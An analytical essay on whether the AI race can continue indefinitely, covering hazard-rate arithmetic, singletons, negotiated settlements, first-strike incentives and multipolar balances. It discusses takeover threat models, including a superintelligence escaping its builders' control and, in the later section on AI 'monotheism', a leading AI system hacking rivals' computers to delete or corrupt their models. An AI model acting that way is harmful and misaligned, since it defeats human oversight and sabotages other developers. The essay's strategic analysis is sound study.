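# Can the AI race go on indefinitely, and does the period of acute AI risk have an end?

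## What it would mean for the race to last or the danger to end

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states advance artificial intelligence (AI) faster than each would if its rivals held back. People who worry about such a race tend to expect it to end, either because one company or government gets too far ahead to be challenged, because the rivals agree on binding limits, because engineers learn to build powerful AI that is safe, or because something goes irreversibly wrong. On this view, the danger arises during an *AI transition*, the change from a world that humans run without advanced AI to a settled world that has it. The most dangerous part of the transition is the *acute risk period*, the years when the yearly chance of irreversible catastrophe from AI is far above its later level.

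In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and sees a "hugely better world on the other side of it". Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. The metaphor implies an ending, because adolescence stops at about the same age for everyone who lives through it.

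Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a set of conference slides on the economics of extinction, put the assumption more generally. They cite the common claim that humanity is living through a once-in-history "time of perils", during which it will either secure stability or perish. They think there are good reasons to believe this, but remark that people have defended it surprisingly little for such an important claim. In a comment reproduced in *Time of perils* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Carl Shulman says he thinks it quite likely that the rate of catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries, with the world "bouncing around" until it finds some stable situation.

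If the race went on indefinitely, two blocs of states and a dozen companies could still be building AI in 2150, with each new system stronger than the last. The leader would be only months ahead. Every few years an experiment would escape its builders' control, or two militaries would misread each other's automated defences, and someone would shut the systems down in time. Diplomats would renew some small agreements and let others lapse. Nobody would have won, signed a lasting settlement or ended the world.

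The AI race and the acute danger could logically continue indefinitely, so anyone who thinks either must end needs an argument from strategy, technology or the mathematics of risk.

### Three separate questions

There are three separate questions here: whether the rivalry sustains itself, whether humanity survives it, and whether the danger per year falls while it lasts. Answering one does not answer the others. A rivalry can sustain itself until it kills everyone. Humanity can survive a dangerous century by luck and still face as much danger at the end as at the start. And the danger could fall steeply while the rivals go on competing, just as flying became much safer over decades of competition between aircraft makers.

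Five combinations of answers matter. The *hazard rate* in the last column is the danger per year.

| Outcome | Does the rivalry last? | Does humanity survive? | Does the hazard rate fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single order | No: one authority can stop it | Probably, unless the authority itself goes wrong | Probably, for the same reason |
| Settlement | The racing stops; other rivalry may go on | Yes, if the terms hold and cover the real dangers | Yes, on the same condition |
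| Catastrophe | No | No | The question lapses |
| Rivalry with falling danger | Yes | Possibly for ever, if the fall is fast enough | Yes |
| Rivalry with lasting danger | Yes, until catastrophe | For a time | No |

The rows overlap. Catastrophe can follow from any of the other four, and a single order can itself be a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as anything that kills everyone or permanently lowers global welfare to about zero, and a sufficiently cruel world government would meet that definition without killing anyone. The picture of 2150 fits both of the bottom rows, and an engineer living in that world might not know which row described it.

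### What would count as an end

The clearest end to a race is a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. Bostrom also counts a moral code, even without an institution behind it, if the code is demanding enough to coordinate the whole of world society. Followers of the code he imagines favor one another, so once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts gain by joining. A thorough enough settlement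 between AI rivals would therefore belong in both the top and second rows of the table.

*Unipolarity* is a weaker condition, in which one party or coalition holds a monopoly of military force. The United States could in principle disarm every other country and leave OpenAI and Anthropic competing as hard as before, because a monopoly of force does not determine how fast private companies train their models. A singleton could control that pace. In the usual account, unipolarity or a singleton would come about through a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to disarm or overrule every rival.

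In the sense used here, a company is racing only if it builds faster than it would without competitors. Building quickly because customers pay for better models does not count. People disagree about whether the United States and China are racing in this sense. According to the transcript of the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*, the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said of the American lead that "every month counts". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position in between. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human,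 but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, whether the two states race still depends partly on what the United States chooses to do.

What would keep a race going is an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour that no party can improve for itself by changing its own conduct alone. Take two laboratories that would both prefer a world in which both slow down. If either slows by itself, it loses customers and influence, and the other carries on. Racing by both is then an equilibrium, even though both dislike it, and wishing for a better outcome does nothing to move them out of it. (Formal models of racing work out when the payoffs really have this shape.)

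Amodei has described something close to this bind between countries. He favours *pacing*, which means advancing AI only as fast as safety work keeps up, but he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian takes up that remark in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody she spoke to seemed to have a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, a policy of getting ahead first and slowing down afterwards never gets to the slowdown. The bind may be weaker than it looks, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories advance partly by following close behind American ones, so an American slowdown would leave them with less to follow. That would change the payoffs, which could change the equilibrium.

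### The arithmetic of survival

How long people survive depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe strikes, *given that it has not struck yet*. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, people alive in year 200 face a 1% chance of catastrophe in that year. But the chance, as of today, that catastrophe strikes in year 200 is only about 0.14%, because the world would first have to avoid catastrophe for 199 years.

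To find the chance of surviving a long period, cut the period into short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is one minus the hazard rate times the length of the slice. Multiply these chances together, let the slices shrink, and the product becomes

S(t) = exp(−X(t))

Here S(t) is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t, and X(t) is the *cumulative risk*, the sum of the hazard rate from now until t. Cumulative risk can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the chance of surviving for ever is positive if X levels off at some finite number and zero if X grows without limit.

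Three examples show how much this matters. Nobody has measured the real hazard rate from AI, so the examples use 1% to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose first that the hazard rate is 1% a year and never changes, so the average wait for the catastrophe is 100 years. After 100 years the cumulative hazard X is 1, and the chance of survival is exp(−1), about 37%. After 1,000 years X is 10, and the chance of survival is about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000.

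If the hazard rate instead starts at the same 1% a year but halves every decade, the total hazard over all time is 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144. The probability of surviving indefinitely is then exp(−0.144), or about 87%. Half of the total hazard falls in the first ten years. In this case the acute risk period does end, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the rivals have stopped competing.

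The awkward case is a hazard rate of 0.01/(1 + t/10), with t in years. It also starts at 1% and falls towards zero, but its sum up to time t is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows without limit. The chance of survival is 79% after 100 years, 63% after 1,000 and about 50% after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. Most people would happily accept a decline this slow, since the chance takes some ten million years to reach 25%. It is still not enough for somebody who cares about the very distant future, because the chance of lasting for ever is zero. If the denominator is squared, the sum stays finite and the chance of lasting for ever is about 90%.

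The two falling curves look alike early on. After ten years, the hazard rate has halved to 0.5% a year on both, and the chance of having survived that long is about 93%. People in year ten would have good reason to celebrate the reduced danger, but they would have almost no way of telling which curve they were on.

### Steps that never stop

Which curve an endless race would follow depends on where the danger comes from. *State risk* continues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. *Transition risk*, or step risk, is the danger the world faces once, in passing from one condition to another. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with an asteroid collision, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen. The total danger of a step does not generally depend on how long the step takes, and the entry calls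 AI perhaps the clearest example. It traces the distinction to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting without AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it.

This sorting works well if there is one large step from a world without advanced AI to a world with it. In the picture of 2150, there is a step every year. Suppose that a new generation of systems arrives annually and each brings a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each of these is a transition risk, but together they produce almost exactly the constant hazard of the first example, with a 37% chance of surviving a century, so people living through them would in effect face a state risk.

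A step can also create a lasting state of risk. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the world has lived with nuclear arsenals ever since. So stopping the race would not necessarily end the danger. In the growth models of risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides, if the danger depends only on the level of technology and that level freezes permanently, the hazard rate stays constant and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the danger comes only from developing new technology, a freeze immediately reduces the hazard rate to zero. To judge whether a halt would help, we need to know which kind of danger AI mostly poses, and it may well pose some of each.

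A race that never halts can last indefinitely only if its steps become safer quickly enough for the sum of their risks to stay finite. An equilibrium between rivals does not guarantee this. Even if no rival ever has a reason to change course, a race with a constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year will last only a century on average. Proving that no rival will ever choose to stop would therefore not prove that the race goes on for ever. Nor is it reassuring that a dangerous race "cannot last" if only a catastrophe would end it.

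### Who is racing in late 2026

American companies lead the race, and several are close together. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the group's index of AI capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard, ranks OpenAI level with Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These three companies and Meta released 12 models in the six weeks to 18 November and 44 over the year so far, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. The main Chinese contenders are Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Both 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk put China six to seven months behind, and ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would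 be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones so closely. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes the lag growing to as much as nine months as Washington tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Estimates of the gap in computing power differ more. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one, while 80,000 Hours gives the United States about 16 times as much as China. China's strength may be its number of competitive laboratories. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

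## The case that the race must end

The leading AI companies and countries are only months apart, and nobody has yet had a lead long enough to relax. Even if this continues for decades, people who doubt that it could continue forever point out that the race could end in victory, settlement or catastrophe. Any one of these would be enough to end it, and each year is another chance for one to happen.

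### Victory

Bostrom made the general argument in the same note where he defined a singleton. His *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

Part of his evidence is historical. People have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend continues, it leads to a single order. In Central Europe, for example, about 300 sovereign states shared the territory of the Holy Roman Empire in 1648, and about seven do now, nearly all of them in the European Union or NATO. But the trend has also run the other way. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. It also can't force a great power to do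 anything that power badly wants to avoid. History alone therefore gives the hypothesis fairly weak support.

Bostrom expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to build, though cryptography could make central control more difficult. A party far enough ahead in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules), could use its lead to stop anyone else from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton, because it could prevent arms races, or a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone was after. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so another disaster might speed up the formation of a singleton.

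The most important step in the argument concerns how long a singleton would last. Bostrom thinks that one with good enough surveillance and security might be stable for ever. The world could then move from rivalry to a singleton but not back. A similar argument works if singletons sometimes break up, as long as they do so much less easily than they form. Suppose that each year of rivalry brings a 1% chance of a singleton, and each year of a singleton brings a 0.01% chance that it breaks up. In the very long run, the world would spend about 99% of its time under a singleton. If the two chances were equal, the figure would be 50%. The great empires of the past did break up, so a lot depends on whether AI would make a ruler harder to remove.

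Bostrom doesn't recommend every kind of singleton. In a world of many states, a badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to emigration or copy a more successful society. If the whole world has one government, none of these can correct its failures. He allows that people who see this danger may resist, which is one reason a singleton might never form.

In 2026, David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, applied a similar argument to the present AI race. He predicts unipolarity, which is less than a full singleton, because he thinks the alternative, a never-ending cold war, is possible but unlikely. In that scenario, hostile great powers would keep large armies and point missiles at each other forever while building better and better AI. Either no side would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or every side that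 did would decide not to. The balance would have to hold even as the rivals carried their weapons into space and built planet-sized superintelligences.

He then works through scenarios written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Those in which the United States and China race at nearly full speed end in war, and Matolcsi can't see how else they would end. He expects unipolarity even if the two countries cooperate. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and AI-driven science would eventually let small countries build weapons just as terrible. The cooperating powers could try to defend everyone against every such weapon, perhaps with bunkers or with protective nanobots in people's bodies. Matolcsi suspects that voters would rather prevent anyone from building the weapons, which requires worldwide surveillance and a monopoly of force. He doubts that this takes superintelligence, because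 a data centre full of AI systems about as capable as human geniuses might be enough.

War may not end the race, though. Matolcsi allows that it could wreck both sides' AI programmes, or that the victor might be unwilling to rule permanently, in which case the race could resume. Being the strongest isn't enough to stop another country's AI programme either. The United States had no serious military rival in 2000, but Matolcsi doubts that it could easily have stopped a Chinese programme then, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have panicked.

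A more basic problem is that the argument seems to treat each year as an independent chance for the cold war to end, though the causes that keep a decisive gap from opening may persist from one year to the next. Copying a leader's methods is usually easier than inventing them, and a hidden submarine with nuclear missiles deters an attack next year for much the same reasons as it does today. If a gap had an independent 2% chance of opening each year and the leader exploited it half the time, the cold war would have a 1% chance of ending each year, and about a 95% chance of ending within three centuries. But if the causes that keep the gap closed last, the rivals don't need a long run of luck for the cold war to continue. The main disagreement is over whether those causes would last as AI improves.

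The danger might also continue after one side has won and the race is over, because the most dangerous systems could still be to come. Matolcsi wants the winner to stop building more powerful AI for a long time, and suggests a default of 100 years before the next large step. He worries that the winners will carry on anyway, because they will have just succeeded by building more powerful AI.

### Settlement

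Rivals who aren't sure of winning might prefer a deal. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post from 2026, makes the best case that they will get one. The title refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who thought Sparta's fear of a growing Athens had made war inevitable. Scholars now speak of a "Thucydides trap" when a rising power frightens an established one. The post credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps.

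The argument starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since fighting destroys things that both sides want and there is nearly always some peaceful bargain that both would prefer. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. The stronger would win a war with 70% probability, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. The stronger can then expect 60 from war and the weaker 20, so any peaceful split that gives the stronger between 60 and 80 is at least as good as war for both. The same reasoning applies to armies in peacetime, since the rivals could agree to disarm in proportion and spend the money on something else.

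The political scientist James Fearon used private information to explain part of the puzzle. If the weaker country wrongly believes that it has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and rejects anything less. The stronger country still wants 60, so together they demand more than the 100 there is to share. They can't resolve this simply by telling each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a secret weapon would help a rival counter it.

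Robert Powell, another political scientist, emphasised the problem of promises that nobody can enforce, which arises even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose the weaker country is growing and will have the 70% chance of winning in five years. It will then expect 60 from a war, so it will never leave its rival more than 40. It would gladly promise today to accept 30 for ever, but nobody could enforce that promise once it is strong. The declining country can fight now and expect 60, or wait and get 40 at best, so it fights unless the five years of peace are worth a great deal to it.

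Inside a country, the state solves this problem by punishing people who break contracts. Countries have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves, as when the American states handed their military power to a federal government. But rival great powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to bind them. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AI could fill that role. An AI in command of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. It could also receive and check secrets that neither side would show to the other. Together, these abilities would deal with both Fearon's problem and Powell's. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, but they note that this could aid coercion as well as cooperation.

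For this to work, the AI systems have to be able to construct such a deal, and people have to trust them. The author considers several ways it could fail:

- A country might forbid its AI systems to bargain. Its leaders could get round an ordinary rule by negotiating themselves or using other systems, so the country would need to have bound itself irrevocably against making deals.
- The parties might want incompatible things. They could still agree to a lottery weighted by their strength, which beats a costly fight. The exception is a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake, and the author finds this case contrived.
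- Nobody might be able to verify the AI systems. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, doesn't show how it will act, and one side could subtly sabotage a successor that they train together. The author replies that the parties need only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative.
- Leaders might refuse to hand over control. By then, however, they may already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and the same trusted systems would be recommending the deal.

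The author does not know when any of this would become feasible. It may not require superhuman intelligence ("a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice"), but working out the deals and building trust could be slow, and one side might win in the meantime.

The last step in the argument is from a deal to a permanent deal. The author expects small agreements to grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, because anyone who accepts a settlement would rather rule out military force permanently than leave the balance open to challenge. This inference seems hasty. A permanent settlement has to reflect how strong each side would have become, as well as how strong it is now. If each government believes that its own AI programme is about to pull ahead, both will ask for more than half of the future, and Fearon's problem returns. They might still sign ten-year agreements, which require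 them to agree about much less. A world of renewable ten-year agreements could be fairly peaceful, but the rivalry would continue.

One commenter on the post objects more bluntly that, as the stakes rise, each side may find the thought of losing intolerable and attack before any negotiation, so that the situation "ends in fire". The commenter asks why AI should improve coordination faster than it increases the risk that somebody takes everything. The post has no real answer. Its author concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but replies that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. Both effects are plausible, but the argument works only if the second is stronger.

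There is some reason to fear that AI will make it harder to judge who would win a war, at least early on. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore each believe they would win. AI might create this uncertainty years before anyone trusts an AI system to resolve it.

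A settlement could also be unjust, because it would serve whoever held power when it was signed. The author imagines the leaders of the great powers using loyal AI systems to permanently expropriate everyone else. If the settlement covered only military force, companies could also keep racing, as they could under unipolarity.

### Catastrophe

If the AI race poses the same danger every year, it will eventually destroy the racers. But anyone who makes this argument still has to explain why the danger wouldn't fall, given that the racers want to live.

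*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. It starts from the assumptions of people who favour racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. It concludes that a state with these beliefs has strong reason to fear a race.

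If American superintelligence could disable nuclear deterrents, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. They might hold off if they hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. They might also hold off if they didn't know about the project, but a project of this size is hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union. If they held off because they thought they might win, the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies would not solve the problem either, because rivals who could no longer keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

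Even if the project survives all that, an AI that can defeat every army on Earth would be a mortal threat to its builders if they lost control of it. It would probably have gained such a large lead over other systems by improving extremely fast, and methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement. If the builders do keep control, the few people in charge will have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They could then carry out a coup and impose a dictatorship, even in a democracy that joined the race to protect itself from one.

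Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. The payoffs are invented, but if racing is anywhere near as bad as the paper claims, a state needs only a little trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice.

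They also explain how a government could knowingly take the risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, they will build theirs.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, is more pessimistic about what rational rivals would do. Tan starts from the finance result that waiting is valuable when an investment is irreversible and its value very uncertain, and that sometimes even competitors will all wait. Yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan models two states that each choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The value of AGI fluctuates randomly, like a share price in standard financial models. In the model, the state that comes second gets roughly nothing,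 and a failed deployment ruins both.

A simplified example shows why states don't wait. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each state loses 1,000 if ruin occurs, and the chance of ruin is 40% no matter who deploys. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway loses 400 on average by waiting. If it deploys first, it faces the same risk of ruin but also has a 60% chance of the prize, which reduces its average loss to 340, so it deploys. The loss from ruin doesn't affect this choice, however large it is, because it is the same either way. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of conditions in which competition pushes both states to deploy at an expected loss. In this model, a smaller disaster wouldn't stop them, because it leaves the prize intact. Mutual suspicion makes things worse, since a developer that considers its rivals careless will feel a duty to deploy first.

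An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws the same conclusion for general readers. Nobody would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But when the explosion would harm everyone and only the winner gets the prize, a state may launch an unfinished, unsafe system just to stop its rival from launching first.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the state does. If the rival in the example were certain to wait, the state would get zero by waiting and lose 340 by deploying, so it would wait too, as in the trust dilemma. Restraint is therefore possible in the model, and Tan proposes encouraging it by giving the runner-up a share of the prize or by making a reckless developer bear enough of the loss itself.

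Both papers also assume that the race ends when one competitor gets superintelligence or AGI and has the others at its mercy. If that moment never comes, most of the reasons to attack first or launch early disappear. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if military gains from AI came gradually, other states could probably keep up and the leader would likely never pull away. That is a strong statement of the view that the race can go on indefinitely. Such a race could still end in an accident, but the strongest reasons to expect states to keep taking wild risks would be gone.

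### Bertrand Russell's forecast

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in *The Future of Mankind*, an essay that UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950 and others to 1951. He predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, the world's population would collapse and the survivors return to barbarism, or a single government would take control of all the major weapons of war. These outcomes roughly correspond to victory, settlement and catastrophe, but none of them happened.

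Russell had good reasons. The Soviet Union had just acquired the atomic bomb, politicians on both sides talked as though they could win a nuclear war, and he thought war would follow if matters drifted until the Soviets had a large stockpile. In 1947, he had already argued that the rest of the world should insist on international control of atomic energy, going to war if necessary. He expected the Soviet government to give way, and if it didn't, he thought a war in the next year or two might be short because only one side would have the bomb. People who are sure that a rivalry must end have a strong reason to force the ending while they are ahead. Doing so in 1947 would have risked a world war to escape a danger that the world has so far survived without one.

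UnHerd offers some guesses about why Russell was wrong, beginning with divine providence. Randall Forsberg, an American campaigner for arms control, gave a more useful list. She argued that the nuclear weapons Russell feared had made all-out war between great powers unthinkable, that modern wealth was too fragile for rich countries to profit from fighting each other, and that democratic values had made aggression harder to justify.

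Matolcsi has a different explanation. He thinks Russell, who had lived through decades of accelerating invention, didn't expect military technology to slow down. In 2000, hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons and nobody could reliably shoot down a long-range missile. This stalemate gave politicians time to learn that they couldn't win a nuclear war. Matolcsi says AI will probably make military technology advance rapidly again, and that Russell's forecast will then come true.

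The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that a general slowdown in technology prevented the disaster Russell expected. People usually date the slowdown from the 1970s, but Russell expected disaster sooner, and military technology advanced rapidly in the 1950s. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Long-range missiles followed, and then submarines that could hide them. Much of this progress made a successful first strike harder, because neither side could be sure of destroying the other's weapons. So the direction technology took, which favoured retaliation over defence, did more to prevent the disaster than any slowdown did.

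Matolcsi's comparison therefore holds only if AI pushes in the opposite direction. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it will, by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence able to stop every missile. Fearon, whose theory of war supports the hope of a settlement, is among those who doubt this. He argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

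### Whether the argument gives a date

Russell's mistake was partly about timing. Someone who said in 1950 that the nuclear rivalry must end *eventually* could not be proved wrong today, or even in 2100.

Matolcsi guesses that Russell's wording implied about 90% confidence in nuclear war or something like a world government by 2000, and that the true chance was around 50%. Spread evenly over 50 years, Russell's figure means a yearly chance of 4.5%, and Matolcsi's 1.4%. The world had about a 3% chance of getting from 1950 to 2026 without either outcome at Russell's rate, and about a 35% chance at Matolcsi's. The absence of both outcomes is therefore strong evidence against Russell's rate. But it fits a much lower rate even better than Matolcsi's, since the chance would have been 93% at 0.1% a year. At that rate, the rivalry would still be certain to end eventually, but it would have an even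 chance of lasting another 700 years.

The claim that the race must end is therefore of little use to a planner. The race is not even certain to end if rivals improve quickly enough at avoiding both war and defeat, just as humanity has a chance of surviving forever if the hazard rate falls fast enough.

Even if the race must end, it also matters which ending comes first. If victory, settlement and catastrophe each have a 1% chance of happening each year, the race lasts 33 years on average and has a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe. If diplomats could raise the yearly chance of settlement to 4%, the chance that catastrophe comes first would fall to one in six.

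Estimating when the race will end requires a further assumption about the speed of change. Matolcsi thinks unipolarity is likely within our lifetime because so much will happen in the next 50 years, though he is less sure of the timing than of the outcome. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's estimate that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If each 50 years of ordinary progress had a 50% chance of ending a rivalry, a century's worth would have a 75% chance. With AI, the chance of the rivalry ending within ten years could therefore be 75%.

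That would be a good reason to expect the race to end soon if the chance of it ending depends on how much technology changes. Some of that chance surely does, since new weapons can upset a balance of power. But some of it depends on how often leaders die, governments fall or an incident at sea gets out of hand, and AI doesn't make those things happen ten times as often. Nobody knows how to divide the chance between the two, so forecasts of when the race will end can differ by centuries, even among people who agree that it must.

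## The case that rivalry can continue without a winner

Matolcsi expects one dominant power mainly because a cold war that never ends seems unlikely to him. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has suggested a reason to distrust that impression. People may think a central authority is the natural outcome only because they can picture it. They can say who would run it and what it would forbid, but nobody could write down a plan for a balance among many powers. If Ngo is right, people who say that every balance must collapse still have to show why.

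The LessWrong commenter 1a3orn also complained that people on the forum, which hosts much of the debate about AI risk, more often assert than demonstrate that several powers can't coexist for long. 1a3orn's counterexamples were the states of Europe and plankton, among which such balances have been quite durable.

### European states and plankton

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, conventionally marks the start of a Europe of sovereign states with no authority above them. In the almost four centuries since, no one has conquered the whole continent. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each came close enough to dominating it to frighten the other states, and each time a coalition stopped them.

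Matolcsi replied by pointing to the shrinking number of states in the old Holy Roman Empire, but mergers among weak states can leave the contest among the strongest as open as before. Larger neighbours absorbed most of the small states, and the largest state to emerge, a united Germany, fought two world wars against powers it could not defeat. His stronger examples are the European Union and NATO, whose members hardly imagine fighting each other. But both still face Russia, and neither has anything like a monopoly of force.

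Plankton are small organisms that drift in seas and lakes. Those that photosynthesize need light and the same few nutrients, such as nitrogen, phosphorus and iron. In the standard theory of competition, steady conditions can support no more species than there are scarce resources, because the species that can survive on the least of a resource eventually starves out the others that depend on it. Only a handful of species should therefore survive, yet a small sample of water may contain dozens. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who called this the paradox of the plankton in 1961, thought so many species survive because conditions keep changing. Starving out a competitor takes many generations, and before that happens, the season changes or the water mixes, which gives a different species the advantage. Later ecologists also pointed to viruses that hit the most common species hardest, and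 to mathematical models in which competition for several nutrients makes the populations rise and fall without end.

For AI, this means that a leader can win only if its lead lasts longer than it takes to eliminate its rivals. If the best laboratory changes every few months and eliminating a competitor takes years, no laboratory leads long enough to do it. But the comparison fails in one important way, because a government, unlike an alga, can notice that it is ahead and strike before conditions change.

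Both examples are also subject to selection bias, since anyone looking for long-lived balances will find the ones that lasted. China's Warring States fought one another for about 250 years, and an observer late in that period could have cited two centuries of balance as evidence that it would continue. Then the state of Qin conquered all the others within a decade, finishing in 221 BC. The European and biological cases show that lasting competition is ordinary, which is enough to answer someone who finds it hard to believe, but whether AI would preserve a balance or break it depends on how AI works.

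### Many AI systems of similar strength

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, describes two possible futures, AI monotheism, in which a single system ends up in control of everything, and AI polytheism, in which many systems of roughly equal strength compete and cooperate for a long time. Most writing about advanced AI has assumed monotheism, but Millidge argues in a 2026 essay that the conditions for it are rather hard to meet.

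To pull far ahead of its rivals, the first AI system that starts to improve itself has to double its abilities many times before they start doing the same. Whether it can depends on how its doubling time compares with its lead. If it is six months ahead and doubles every three months, it will be two doublings ahead, or four times as capable, when its rivals start, and it will stay four times as capable if everyone then improves at the same pace. If it doubled every week, it would be 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. Early writers on self-improving AI expected doublings in seconds or hours because they imagined a mind that thinks as fast as a computer chip switches, but current models produce at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) a second. Millidge adds that training a successor takes three to six months, which allows very few rounds of improvement in a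 close race.

He also suspects that the rounds get harder. Developers have to double their training resources for each further reduction in a model's errors, and new chips and power supplies take months or years no matter how clever their designer is. He admits this evidence is circumstantial. An AI that could learn new skills as it went along, without anyone training a successor, might improve much faster.

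The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks its best chance would be to break into their computers and delete their models or quietly corrupt their training. Winning elections or buying up all the chips would probably take too long if the rivals were only months behind. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would also make any advantage short-lived.

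A small lead might still grow slowly into dominance, but rivals may be able to prevent this by joining forces. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which more land supports more people, who produce more science and soldiers, which help take more land. A player who gets ahead usually beats computer opponents, but much less often beats other humans, who can see what is happening and unite against the leader. A leader four times as strong as each of five rivals can beat any one of them but is weaker than all five together. After some shifting of alliances, the players tend to settle into two nearly equal blocs that fight for the rest of the game. Millidge thinks a similar stalemate among AI systems could continue indefinitely, even through random shocks.

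The argument works only if the leader's advantage is modest, since no coalition would help against a system 67 million times as capable. The coalition must also hold together, even though each member would prefer the others to do the fighting and the leader can offer one of them a share of the spoils. Millidge concedes that coalitions form more easily in games, where players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning, than they did among historical empires. AI could also remove an old limit on the size of organisations. Large empires and companies suffer because their officials pursue their own interests and misunderstand each other. Copies of one AI might share their thoughts directly and have no careers of their own, so the biggest AI organisation could keep benefiting from its size for longer than any human one has.

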